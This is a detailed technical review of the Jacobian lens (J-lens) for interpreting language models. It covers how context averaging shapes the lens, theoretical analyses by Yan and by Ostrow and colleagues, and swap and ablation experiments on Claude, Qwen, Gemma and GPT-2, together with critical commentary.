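Gurnee and colleagues compared several versions of the lens on Sonnet 4.5. They measured how often each version revealed a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars", and how much the model's output changed when they ablated that concept's vector. The results were fairly consistent across versions.

The derivatives can end at different layers. The published pseudocode uses the final layer by default, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the last layer mostly calibrates the next-token prediction. Stopping one layer early was slightly better at revealing intermediate concepts when combined with averaging by the mean. Freezing attention, which removes the pointing term from the derivatives, sometimes increased the effect of ablations.

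They also tried the median instead of the mean, because a few texts or positions can have very large Jacobians, and taking the median of each matrix entry limits their influence. But with the median, $J^\top u_w$ is no longer the average gradient of the token's score, because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians.

Another choice is which target positions to include. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with lenses computed from 200 texts. They found that a small share of source–target pairs had much larger Jacobians than the rest, so they also tried keeping only the largest. The table shows averages over six tasks. The next-token column counts the consecutive layers, going back from the last, at which the top token is the true next token. The concept column counts the combinations of layer and position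 at which a known intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens.

| Pairs included | Next token | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Largest 50% | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Largest 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Same-position pairs contributed to both the next-token prediction and the concepts, although Yan and colleagues had expected them to carry the prediction and the other pairs to carry the concepts. Leaving out the same-position pairs lowered both measures, and using them alone kept about 91% of the concept score. Keeping only the largest 10% or 20% of pairs raised the concept score by about 18%, but not on every task, and on multi-step questions it fell slightly. The concept score also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a lens that showed the right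 concept at more positions would score higher even if it showed the same concept on unrelated prompts.

Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight later positions by distance, multiplying the Jacobian for a distance of $\tau$ tokens by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. With $\omega=0$, every distance counts equally. With $\omega=\pi$, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, so an effect that stays constant from token to token cancels out, while one that flips sign at every token adds up. They suggest that such lenses could isolate fast-changing information such as syntax. So far they have tested them only on a small artificial task, with an ideal statistical predictor and a two-layer transformer.

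The J-lens works well even when averaged over little text. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000 and found that the J-lens already outperformed the logit and tuned lenses with 10, with modest gains after that. Using 10 sequences instead of 1,000 takes a hundredth of the computation, or about 41,000 backward passes at $d=4{,}096$. Changing which tokens were included in the average, for example by leaving out the first few in each sequence, made no meaningful difference.

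## What does averaging over contexts keep, and what does it discard?

Averaging keeps the effects that a change has in most contexts and cancels those that vary between contexts. A direction in the residual stream can therefore strongly affect the output in every text and still be missing from the averaged Jacobian. To explain what remains, Yan and colleagues treat the averaged Jacobian as an approximation to a fitted linear map, while Ostrow and colleagues analyse how consistent each direction's effects are across positions and texts.

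### A mean unlike its members

The mean of several Jacobians need not resemble any of them. For example,

$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}0.55&0\\0&0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the left amplifies one direction ten times as much as the other, but their mean amplifies both equally. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that if every matrix has the same steeply falling singular values, but pairs them with a shared set of directions in random order, the singular values of the mean all approach the same number.

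They also compared the mean with the individual Jacobians described earlier, which came from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. The texts came from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, contract clauses and recipes. For each Jacobian, they took the logarithms of the 100 largest singular values and plotted these spectra in two dimensions. They then added the spectrum of the mean to the plot, and made similar plots for the singular vectors. They present the plots as a visual demonstration that the mean can differ greatly from the individual matrices, but don't quantify the difference.

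All of these Jacobians link a position to the next one. A Jacobian from a position to itself also includes the skip connection, which adds the same identity matrix in every context. The mean may therefore resemble same-position Jacobians more closely, and the Jacobian lens also includes same-position Jacobians in its average.

### The average effect of a fixed change

Averaging exactly preserves the mean first-order effect of a change $\delta$. Because matrix multiplication is linear, multiplying $\delta$ by the mean Jacobian gives the mean of $J_c\delta$ over contexts $c$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses this to interpret J-lens vectors when Jacobians vary across contexts. If we add the same small change of a given length at every position, the change along a token's J-lens vector raises that token's score most on average, to first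 order and before the final normalisation.

This direction can still be a poor guide to any one text. Suppose the gradients of a token's score in two texts are $(5,1)$ and $(-5,1)$. Their average is $(0,1)$, and a step of length 1 in that direction raises the score by 1 in both texts. A step along $(1,0)$ raises the score by 5 in the first text and lowers it by 5 in the second. The J-lens vector is the best single direction for both texts together, but it leaves out the direction that changes the score most in each text.

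Users of the lens accept the loss of context-specific information because they want to know what a state generally means. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, describes a single prompt's Jacobian as a mixture of general structure and the prompt's context. Averaging is supposed to leave the model's general tendency to output a word.

A model need not have such a disposition, but *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, offers a guess about why it would. Many parts of the model have to use the same direction for a concept to exchange information about it. Over many prompts, training should reinforce a shared direction, while accidental directions cancel out. The reviewer still calls averaging crude and expects noisy directions even for concepts that the lens can detect.

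Comparisons between models suggest that the average contains more than noise. Murphy and Brostow computed J-lens vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. They measured which words had similar vectors in each model, then scored how well these patterns agreed between families, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same pattern. Agreement rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Much of this agreement comes from the unembeddings, which reached 0.64 on their own. When they reset the layers of ten models to random weights but kept the trained unembedding, agreement was 0.57, so the trained layers add about 0.2.

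### When the average equals a fitted slope

In the earlier example with two correlated features, the derivative was 1 but the fitted slope was 2.6. Yan and colleagues use Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, to show when an average derivative and a fitted slope are equal.

In one dimension, let $h$ have a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$. The derivative of this density is $p'(h) = -\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h)$. If $f$ doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts gives

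$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int f(h)(h-\mu)\,p(h)\,dh = \frac{\text{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line through the values of $f$. With more dimensions, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

If $f(h)=h^3$ and $h$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$, and the fitted slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$, which is also 3. If $h$ instead follows a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, the average derivative is still 3. But the Laplace distribution has heavier tails, and these extreme values of $h$ raise $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$ to 6, which doubles the fitted slope.

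Yan and colleagues derive a formula for this gap. Let $s(h)$ be the gradient of $\log p(h)$, which for a normal distribution is a linear function of $h$. For any other distribution, let $r(h)$ be the difference between $s(h)$ and the linear function for a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. If $W^*$ is the fitted slope and $\tilde f$ is the output minus its mean, then

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde f(h)\,r(h)^\top\right].$$

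In the Laplace example, both sides equal 3. Even the best slope leaves an error if $f$ is curved, so Yan and colleagues include a second term for this nonlinear error. The best line in the example has a mean squared error of 54, and a line with the average derivative as its slope has an error of 63. The extra 9 is the squared gap between the slopes times the variance of $h$. Their formula for the total error adds the squared gap without multiplying it by the variance, so it is correct only when the states have variance 1 in every direction.

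They estimated both terms at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both terms and the measured error of the lens shrank as the source layer approached the output. They conclude that the two biases explain why the J-lens works badly in early layers. But the trend is weak support for the theory, because almost any approximation of the remaining layers improves when fewer layers remain.

Ostrow and colleagues object that the argument relies on Gaussian states. States in transformers have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The formula for the gap still holds for such states, but the gap may be large, and the averaged Jacobian may be far from the best linear map.

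Stein's lemma also requires the output to depend only on the source state. Yan and colleagues define $f$ as a function of that state, but a transformer's output also depends on states at other positions, which tend to vary with the source state. In the earlier example, $y = h + 2c$, suppose $h$ and $c$ are both normal. The lemma then applies to the average output at each value of $h$, which is $2.6h$ and has a slope of 2.6, but a backward pass holds $c$ fixed and returns 1. Gaussian states alone therefore wouldn't make the J-lens a fitted map.

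### Which pairs of positions contribute most

The averaged Jacobian combines the Jacobians of thousands of pairs of positions in each text. Yan and colleagues measured each pair's contribution in Qwen3-8B by the squared norm of its Jacobian, which they call its energy. Total energy fell from early to late layers, and a small share of pairs accounted for most of it, especially in late layers.

Yan and colleagues plotted the positions of the 400 source-target pairs with the most energy at each layer, about 13% of the total. Many were on or near the diagonal, where the source and target are at the same position or close together. Others formed straight lines across the map, because some source positions affected many later positions and some target positions responded to many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues link the diagonal to predictions of the next few tokens. They call a position on one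 of the lines a "sparse concept" position if it recurs across prompts and falls on an interpretable token.

Both patterns could have simpler causes. Near the end of the model, the Jacobian from a position to itself approaches the identity matrix, while the Jacobians between positions approach zero. A bright diagonal in late layers would therefore appear in an untrained transformer too. The lines may partly reflect vector lengths. Normalisation divides by a vector's length, so a change of fixed size has more effect at a position with a short vector, whatever that vector represents.

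Yan and colleagues' inference that a minority of pairs dominates the averaged Jacobian doesn't follow from the energies, because energy squares the size of each matrix and the average doesn't. Suppose one pair has an effect of 10 and 100 other pairs each have an effect of 1 in the same direction. The first pair has half the energy but contributes only 10 of the total effect of 110.

The filtering test is a more direct check of how much the low-energy pairs matter. In the earlier table, the concept score rose from 18.71 with all pairs to 22.14 when the weakest 80% were removed, and fell only to 16.45 when only 1% of the pairs were kept.

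This score, which Yan and colleagues call a recall rate, is a count of combinations of layer and position. They don't divide it by the total number of combinations, so longer prompts can score higher, and tasks with large counts have more influence on the average. On multilingual prompts, the top 20% of pairs raised the score from 40.07 to 48.40, about 40% of the total gain over the six tasks. The score rose from 14.40 to 19.03 for spelling mistakes and from 4.70 to 6.36 for word associations.

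The gain on most tasks suggests that the weak pairs add some noise. However, the test covers only one model, and Yan and colleagues describe their work as in progress.

### Magnitude and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues explain what survives averaging without assuming Gaussian states. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from a source to a target $\tau$ tokens later. The distance $\tau$ is the lag. Let $G_c$ be the average over lags in one context, and $J$ the average of $G_c$ over contexts. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they define

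$$a = \underset{c,\tau}{\text{mean}}\,\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\text{mean}_c\,\|G_cv\|}{\text{mean}_{c,\tau}\,\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\|Jv\|}{\text{mean}_c\,\|G_cv\|}.$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response to a change along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of it that remains after averaging over lags, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. When we multiply the three factors, the denominators cancel:

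$$\|Jv\| = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c.$$

The product is the direction's weight in the lens. The leading right singular vector of $J$ is the direction with the largest weight, and each later singular vector has the largest weight among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Suppose every response lies along a single output direction, so we can write it as a number. The table compares four source directions in two equally common contexts with two lags.

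| Direction | Context A, lags 1 and 2 | Context B, lags 1 and 2 | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite in the two contexts | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating between lags | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4, 0 | 1, −3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Each response along the second direction is three times as large as those along the steady one, but the responses cancel when averaged, so the direction disappears from the lens. Ostrow and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If a text begins with the rule "today is opposite day", the model has to process each later statement differently. A change that raises the score of "yes" in ordinary text might then lower it.

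How much cancels depends on how common each context is. If the rule appeared in only 1% of texts, the direction would have a weight of $0.99\times3 - 0.01\times3 = 2.94$, close to its full magnitude. The lens would describe ordinary texts well but have the wrong sign on texts with the rule.

Effects can cancel without being opposite. Suppose the same change moves the output by 1 in each of 1,000 contexts, and the directions are all perpendicular to each other. The average then has a length of $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.03$. Ostrow and colleagues use this to argue that the leading directions of the lens are close to those that all contexts share. They assume that the context-specific part of the Jacobian is typically no larger than the shared part. Under this assumption, if the overlap between contexts is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the context-specific part of the average is at most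 a tenth of the size of the shared part. They haven't measured this overlap in language models.

The earlier finding that ten texts work almost as well as 1,000 is indirect evidence for shared directions. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* adds that even a single text gives respectable results. But one text contains thousands of pairs of positions, so using a single text still involves a lot of averaging.

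The factorisation holds for any set of matrices, so no experiment could contradict it. It helps separate the possible reasons for a low weight, but the split depends on the order of averaging. If we average over contexts first, the mixed direction has values of 2.5 at lag 1 and −1.5 at lag 2. The average size is still 2, so nothing has cancelled yet. All the cancellation then happens between lags, giving one coherence of 0.25 instead of two, 0.75 and 0.33.

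### Tests on a hidden Markov model

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task in which they could control each factor. A hidden Markov model generates the sequences from three hidden variables, each with a position on a ring. At every step, a variable either advances by a fixed number of positions, with some random jitter, or jumps to a random position. About 20% of tokens reveal all three positions, and the rest reveal nothing. To predict the next token, a model has to retain the last revealed positions and update its estimates.

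The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability estimate for each variable. An observation's effect on the estimate shrinks by a factor $|\alpha|$ with each step and rotates by the angle $\theta$ that the variable moves around the ring. The next revealing token erases it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tokens reveal the variables, the average effect shrinks by $r = |\alpha|(1-\varepsilon)$ per lag. Adding up the rotating effects over a long run of lags, starting from lag 1, gives a lens weight of

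$$\frac{|\alpha|\,r}{|1-re^{i\theta}|}.$$

For one of their settings, $|\alpha|$ is 0.768 and $r$ is 0.615. A variable that stays in place has $\theta=0$ and a weight of 1.23. A variable that moves halfway around an eight-place ring each step has $\theta=\pi$ and a weight of only 0.29, because the effects alternate in sign. The filter uses both variables equally well to predict the next token.

Three experiments varied one property at a time. The experiment on context coherence used rings with two places and added a key to each token. The key determines whether the next token shows a variable's true place or the opposite one. The model always sees the key, so it can recover the true place, but the same displayed place has opposite meanings under the two keys. The table gives the intended settings and the predicted factors for the Bayes filter.

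| Property varied | Settings | Factor affected | Predicted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving on without a random jump | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Places moved per step on an eight-place ring | 0, 2, 4 | Lag coherence | 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| Share of tokens that show the opposite place | 0%, 12.5%, 50% | Context coherence | 1, 0.75, 0 |

The Bayes filter's measured factors matched these predictions. Ostrow and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on the same tasks, eight times per task. They computed the lens at the input to each layer and checked which variable each singular vector matched. For the transformers, the theory predicts only the order of the variables, because the transformer's lens measures effects on token scores, while the filter's measures effects on probabilities.

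When they varied magnitude, the order of the three variables was right in every run at both layers. When they varied lag coherence, the order was wrong in only one run, at the second layer. A random order would be right one time in six, so this is strong evidence for the theory on this task.

Context coherence also followed the predicted order, but the results were noisier. Some of the lens's directions corresponded to the key, or to whether a token revealed anything, instead of the hidden variables. The variable with a predicted coherence of 0 scored much higher in the transformers, and the coherent variables scored lower than predicted. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards representations that don't depend on context. If large models are too, the lens would miss less than the theory implies. However, Ostrow and colleagues estimated the directions by regression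 on the transformer's states, and these directions may have included other variables, which could also have raised the coherence.

They also predicted when two variables would swap ranks in the lens. At each step, one variable had a 95% chance of moving a fixed distance around a ring and otherwise jumped at random. The other either stayed in place or jumped at random, and its persistence is its chance of staying. If the moving variable turns a quarter of the ring per step, their formula puts the swap at a persistence of about 0.65. A stationary variable that jumps at random 35% of the time can therefore outrank a moving one that jumps 5% of the time, because its effects don't rotate. In 220 transformers, the swap occurred within about 0.07 of the predictions, which erred in opposite directions at the two layers.

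The frequency-selective lenses described earlier can recover a rotating variable, because their frequency setting $\omega$ replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\omega$ in the formula. With $\omega=\pi$, the alternating variable's weight rises from 0.29 to 1.23, and the stationary variable's weight falls to 0.29. Ostrow and colleagues varied $\omega$ over its full range and found that each variable had the most weight when $\omega$ matched that variable's rotation, in both the Bayes filter and a transformer. They report this for one training run. Changing $\omega$ wouldn't recover a variable whose effects cancel across contexts.

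### Including the source position

The theory excludes pairs at the same position (lag 0), which the original lens includes. The factorisation works for any set of lags, so it still holds with lag 0 included, but the weights change. In the Bayes filter, including lag 0 divides each weight by $r$. The order in the three experiments stays the same, but the swap in the example above moves from a persistence of 0.65 to about 0.52.

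The difference may be larger in language models. At lag 0, the skip connection carries every direction to the output unchanged in every context, so directions that cancel at later lags can still have some weight. In the filtering experiment by Yan and colleagues, a lens without same-position pairs lost about 20% of its concept score. The theory therefore describes how the lens treats effects on later tokens better than it describes the complete lens.

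### What a direction's weight doesn't measure

A direction can be important even if it has a low weight in the lens. In the experiment with keys, the transformer must use a variable's place to predict the next token, whether or not the display is reversed. The evidence has the opposite meaning half of the time, so the predicted weight is zero. A researcher who looked only at the lens's leading directions could miss a variable that the model uses in every sequence.

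The weight also doesn't indicate how much states vary along a direction, because the Jacobian describes how the model responds to a change, not how often such changes occur in ordinary text. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example that has two directions. The model's response to the first is the same in every context, while its responses to the second cancel in the average, so the lens keeps only the first. If the states have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the direction the lens keeps accounts for about 1% of the variance. Swapping the variances raises this to about 99% without changing the lens.

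Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space components account for less than 10% of the variance. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it, because the theory would be equally consistent with 90%. The limit of about 25 J-lens vectors per state also keeps the share low.

A researcher can measure how much of a token's gradient survives averaging by dividing the length of its J-lens vector, which is the average gradient, by the average length of the individual gradients. This takes only one backward pass per text. For the two gradients in the earlier example, $(5,1)$ and $(-5,1)$, the ratio is about 0.2. When the ratio is this low, the researcher can use the gradient on the prompt under study instead of the average.

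## Do the directions found this way drive the model's behaviour?

Changing a model's state along J-lens vectors often changes its answers in the expected way. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one unspoken concept for another while Claude models answered questions, the answer changed to match in 54% to 70% of trials. Some effect on the output is expected by definition, because each vector is the direction that raises a token's score on average. Tests are therefore most informative when the swapped concept and the answer are different words. Other researchers report similar results on open models, but the logit lens did better in a test on GPT-2.

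### Three lenses on the same prompts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Answering each prompt requires a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the expected output, such as "Mars" in the earlier example with the answer "red". The sets cover multi-step facts, word associations, prompts in several languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, planned rhymes and spelling mistakes. The researchers read each lens at one chosen token position and counted the concept as found if it ranked among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of $k$ into a score that equals 1 if a lens always ranks the concept first.

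The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and larger for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the output is unlikely to show the concept.

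The score counts only the best layer, which helps the logit lens because that lens often finds the concept late in the model. The score also does not account for false alarms. It measures how well a lens finds a concept the researcher already knows to look for, which is easier than deciding which of ten unfamiliar words to trust.

The J-lens is mostly the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the steps before the answer. Poor prediction doesn't count against the lens for that purpose, but it isn't evidence for the lens either, because a matrix of random numbers would also predict badly.

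To test whether the model uses the directions, they removed the state's component along each lens's vector for the known concept and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. On multi-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction.

A large divergence shows that the output changed, but not that the change was related to the concept. Swaps are a more specific test, because each one should produce a particular new answer. In all three Claude models tested, swaps along J-lens vectors produced the predicted answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors.

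### Swapping a concept the model never says

The main swap test used 50 questions with one unspoken step, like the earlier question about the legs of the animal that spins webs. For each question, Gurnee and colleagues picked a random replacement from the same category as the true intermediate concept and swapped the two at every token position. A swap succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

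Swapping the vectors for "spider" and "ant" could change the model's answer through a shortcut. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", the swap also partly exchanges the answers. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the shortcut explained the effect, both swaps should work at the same depth. The swaps of intermediate concepts worked earlier, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

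Two further examples are hard to explain by overlap between words. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night." At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, even though the "light" vector wasn't built to promote "morning".

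In the second example, the model saw a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A. The prompt stated that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and asked it to repeat or switch its choice by answering with one letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these contents between the two prompts reversed the choice in both cases. The vectors for "repeat" and "switch" have no obvious link to the letters A and B, so later layers must have combined the strategy with the previous choice. But the prompt named both strategies, and one pair of prompts can't show how often such a swap works.

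Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger test of whether many different computations can use the same vector. They wrote prompts with different questions about the same item, such as the capital, main language or continent of France, and applied the same swap of "France" for "China" to each one. The test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 swaps overall. The answer changed correctly in 76 cases (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

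The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed mostly when the state had little similarity to the original concept's J-lens vector before the intervention, which left little along that vector to exchange. The model may hold small numbers along other directions, or it may process them without using anything like the J-space. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

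### The small part of a concept that lies in the J-space

Other vectors for the same concepts might work equally well in these swaps, so the swaps don't show that J-lens vectors are special. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" and a concept, recorded the state just before its reply, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then used sparse decomposition to split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

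The researchers tested both the J-space part and the remainder of the concept vectors on a simple reporting task. The model had to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as a sport, and then name it. For example, if the model was about to name soccer, they could replace soccer with rugby along the full J-lens vectors, the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, or the remainders. They counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

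They repeated the comparison on 90 questions that involve an unspoken intermediate step. They built the vector for each intermediate concept from prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different things about it. The J-space part, now made from 25 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance. They counted a result as a success if the new answer ranked first.

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: target in top five | Unspoken step: new answer ranked first |
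|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row comes from a control for the possibility that the remainder works only indirectly, since later layers might detect a concept in it and write that concept into the J-space. To block this route, the researchers recorded the state's coordinates along the relevant J-lens vectors in a normal run, then reset them to those values during the swap, which is called clamping. The remainder's effect on the naming task disappeared, and its effect on the questions with an unspoken step fell from 28% to 6%.

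Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space part of the vector, though small, makes a concept available for report. The naming experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers, for three reasons.

The first reason is that the two parts differ in length. A part with 6.5% of a vector's squared length has about 25% of its length, while the remainder has about 97%. In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size, which lengthened the J-space part almost four times as much as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that a change of fixed length has more effect along the J-space part, but not how much each part contributes at its natural length.

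The split also favours the J-space part. In the earlier France example, the state was $(3.3, 0.4, 5)$ and the remainder was $(0,0,5)$, which is perpendicular to the J-lens vectors for both "France" and "China". A remainder is always perpendicular to the J-lens vectors used in the decomposition if the algorithm has found the best coefficients. If the vector for "rugby" is among the 16, adding the remainder has no first-order effect on the score of "rugby", on average over contexts. The low success rate of 5% therefore largely follows from how the remainder is defined.

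Clamping has a similar problem when the model must name the concept. In the model's last layers, J-lens vectors are nearly the same as unembedding vectors. Holding the coordinate for "rugby" at its original value in those layers therefore also holds the score of "rugby" nearly constant, so the clamp would stop the model from naming "rugby" whichever path the information took through the model.

The questions with an unspoken step largely avoid the last two problems, because the answer is a different word from the unspoken concept. If the concept is China and the question asks for its capital, removing or clamping "China" doesn't fix the score of "Beijing", unless "Beijing" is also among the 25 vectors. The drop from 28% to 6% is therefore better evidence that the J-space is an intermediate step in reaching the answer. The 28% also suggests that later layers can turn the remainder into J-space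 content, so the model doesn't hold the concept only in the J-space.

### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing most of what the lens shows, rather than swapping one concept. At every token position, over a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the state's projection onto each. They exempted the vectors for the normal model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply delete the answer. They tested three strengths of ablation, which differed in how many layers they covered.

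At the heaviest setting, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell from near perfect to almost zero. Its performance on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a given passage, stayed at or near its normal level.

The contrast fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, because SQuAD supplies the answer in the text. Difficulty is another possible explanation, since performance on an easy task might hold up under any damage of that size. A comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reduces this concern. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. The written steps gave the model another place to keep intermediate results.

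### How much of the effect is built in?

A J-lens vector for "rugby" is the average gradient of the score for "rugby". If adding it to a state makes the model more likely to output "rugby", this mostly confirms that the code computed the right gradient. But the definition doesn't guarantee this effect for changes as large as the ones tested, so the 88% success rate on the naming task also shows that the average gradient still predicts the direction of the effect there.

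The definition of a J-lens vector also doesn't specify when the word should appear, because it averages over target positions. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any thought it detected. They then added one J-lens vector to every token of the user's message. With the vector for "lightning", the model named lightning at the point in its reply where it reported the thought, but not before. The vector therefore doesn't make the model say the word at the first opportunity.

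The definition of the J-lens also doesn't specify how this information travels through the model. The researchers used the model's weights to find the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately. Switching off these heads cut the rate at which the model reported the implanted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

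The strongest evidence that these directions drive behaviour comes from swaps that change a word other than the ones the vectors stand for, such as those with the poem and the repeated choice. The definition links the vector for "switch" to the word "switch", but it doesn't determine that the model will treat the vector as an instruction to choose B. J-lens vectors don't always drive the model's computation, however. If they did, the same swap would work for more than 40% of the questions about countries, months, animals and numbers.

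Measurements of the weights are harder to interpret. MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that many parts of the model read them. But Ostrow and colleagues showed that J-lens vectors tend to align with the directions that the averaged Jacobian amplifies most, so some extra amplification is expected.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors make a similar objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts and published. They argue that we should expect a J-lens search to find vectors with large internal effects, even if each vector produces its effects in a different way.

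Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a limited store of information that many specialised brain processes share. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels with the workspace they described in humans, but note that the model largely lacks recurrent activity and that sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace has yet to be fully demonstrated. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are unusually accessible to the model, but want more evidence that these form a single system.

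### Reproductions on Qwen and Gemma

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in an invited commentary that his team reproduced several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The effects therefore aren't specific to Claude or to Anthropic's code. The team computed the lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile, a large public text collection. They left out the first four tokens of each text because those tokens had unusually long state vectors. They also computed a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from only four texts. It seemed to work reasonably well, but they didn't check it closely.

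Nanda found the swaps of unspoken concepts the most convincing part of the original work. He considered another explanation, in which a model gets Paris by adding a general "Frenchness" to a general "capital city" direction instead of taking two steps. On Claude, the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap is evidence against this. On Qwen, however, he saw some prompts where swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. The two-step interpretation may therefore hold for only some questions. He considers the poem and the repeated choice harder to explain away.

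He expects the lens to be less reliable for interventions than for reading. A J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind. Making the intervention stronger to compensate also amplifies the part of the vector that is wrong.

Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later target positions. He reads the original comparison as showing that versions limited to the source position beat the logit lens only slightly. The filtering experiment by Yan and colleagues on Qwen3-8B suggests that later positions matter less, since same-position pairs alone kept most of the concept score. The two tests use different models and scores, so they don't settle how much later positions contribute.

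Nanda's team also reported a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Several tokens that translate as "what does it mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that could also be prose. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading. He calls this preliminary, and the team hasn't ruled out that the steering simply disrupted the model.

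The evidence on Gemma is weaker. The earlier "Spiders" readout from Gemma 3 4B involved no intervention, so it can't show that the model used the concept.

### The failure on GPT-2

The replication attempt mentioned earlier, on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), found no advantage for the J-lens. The first lens was built from 30 texts, and a second built from 150 gave almost the same result.

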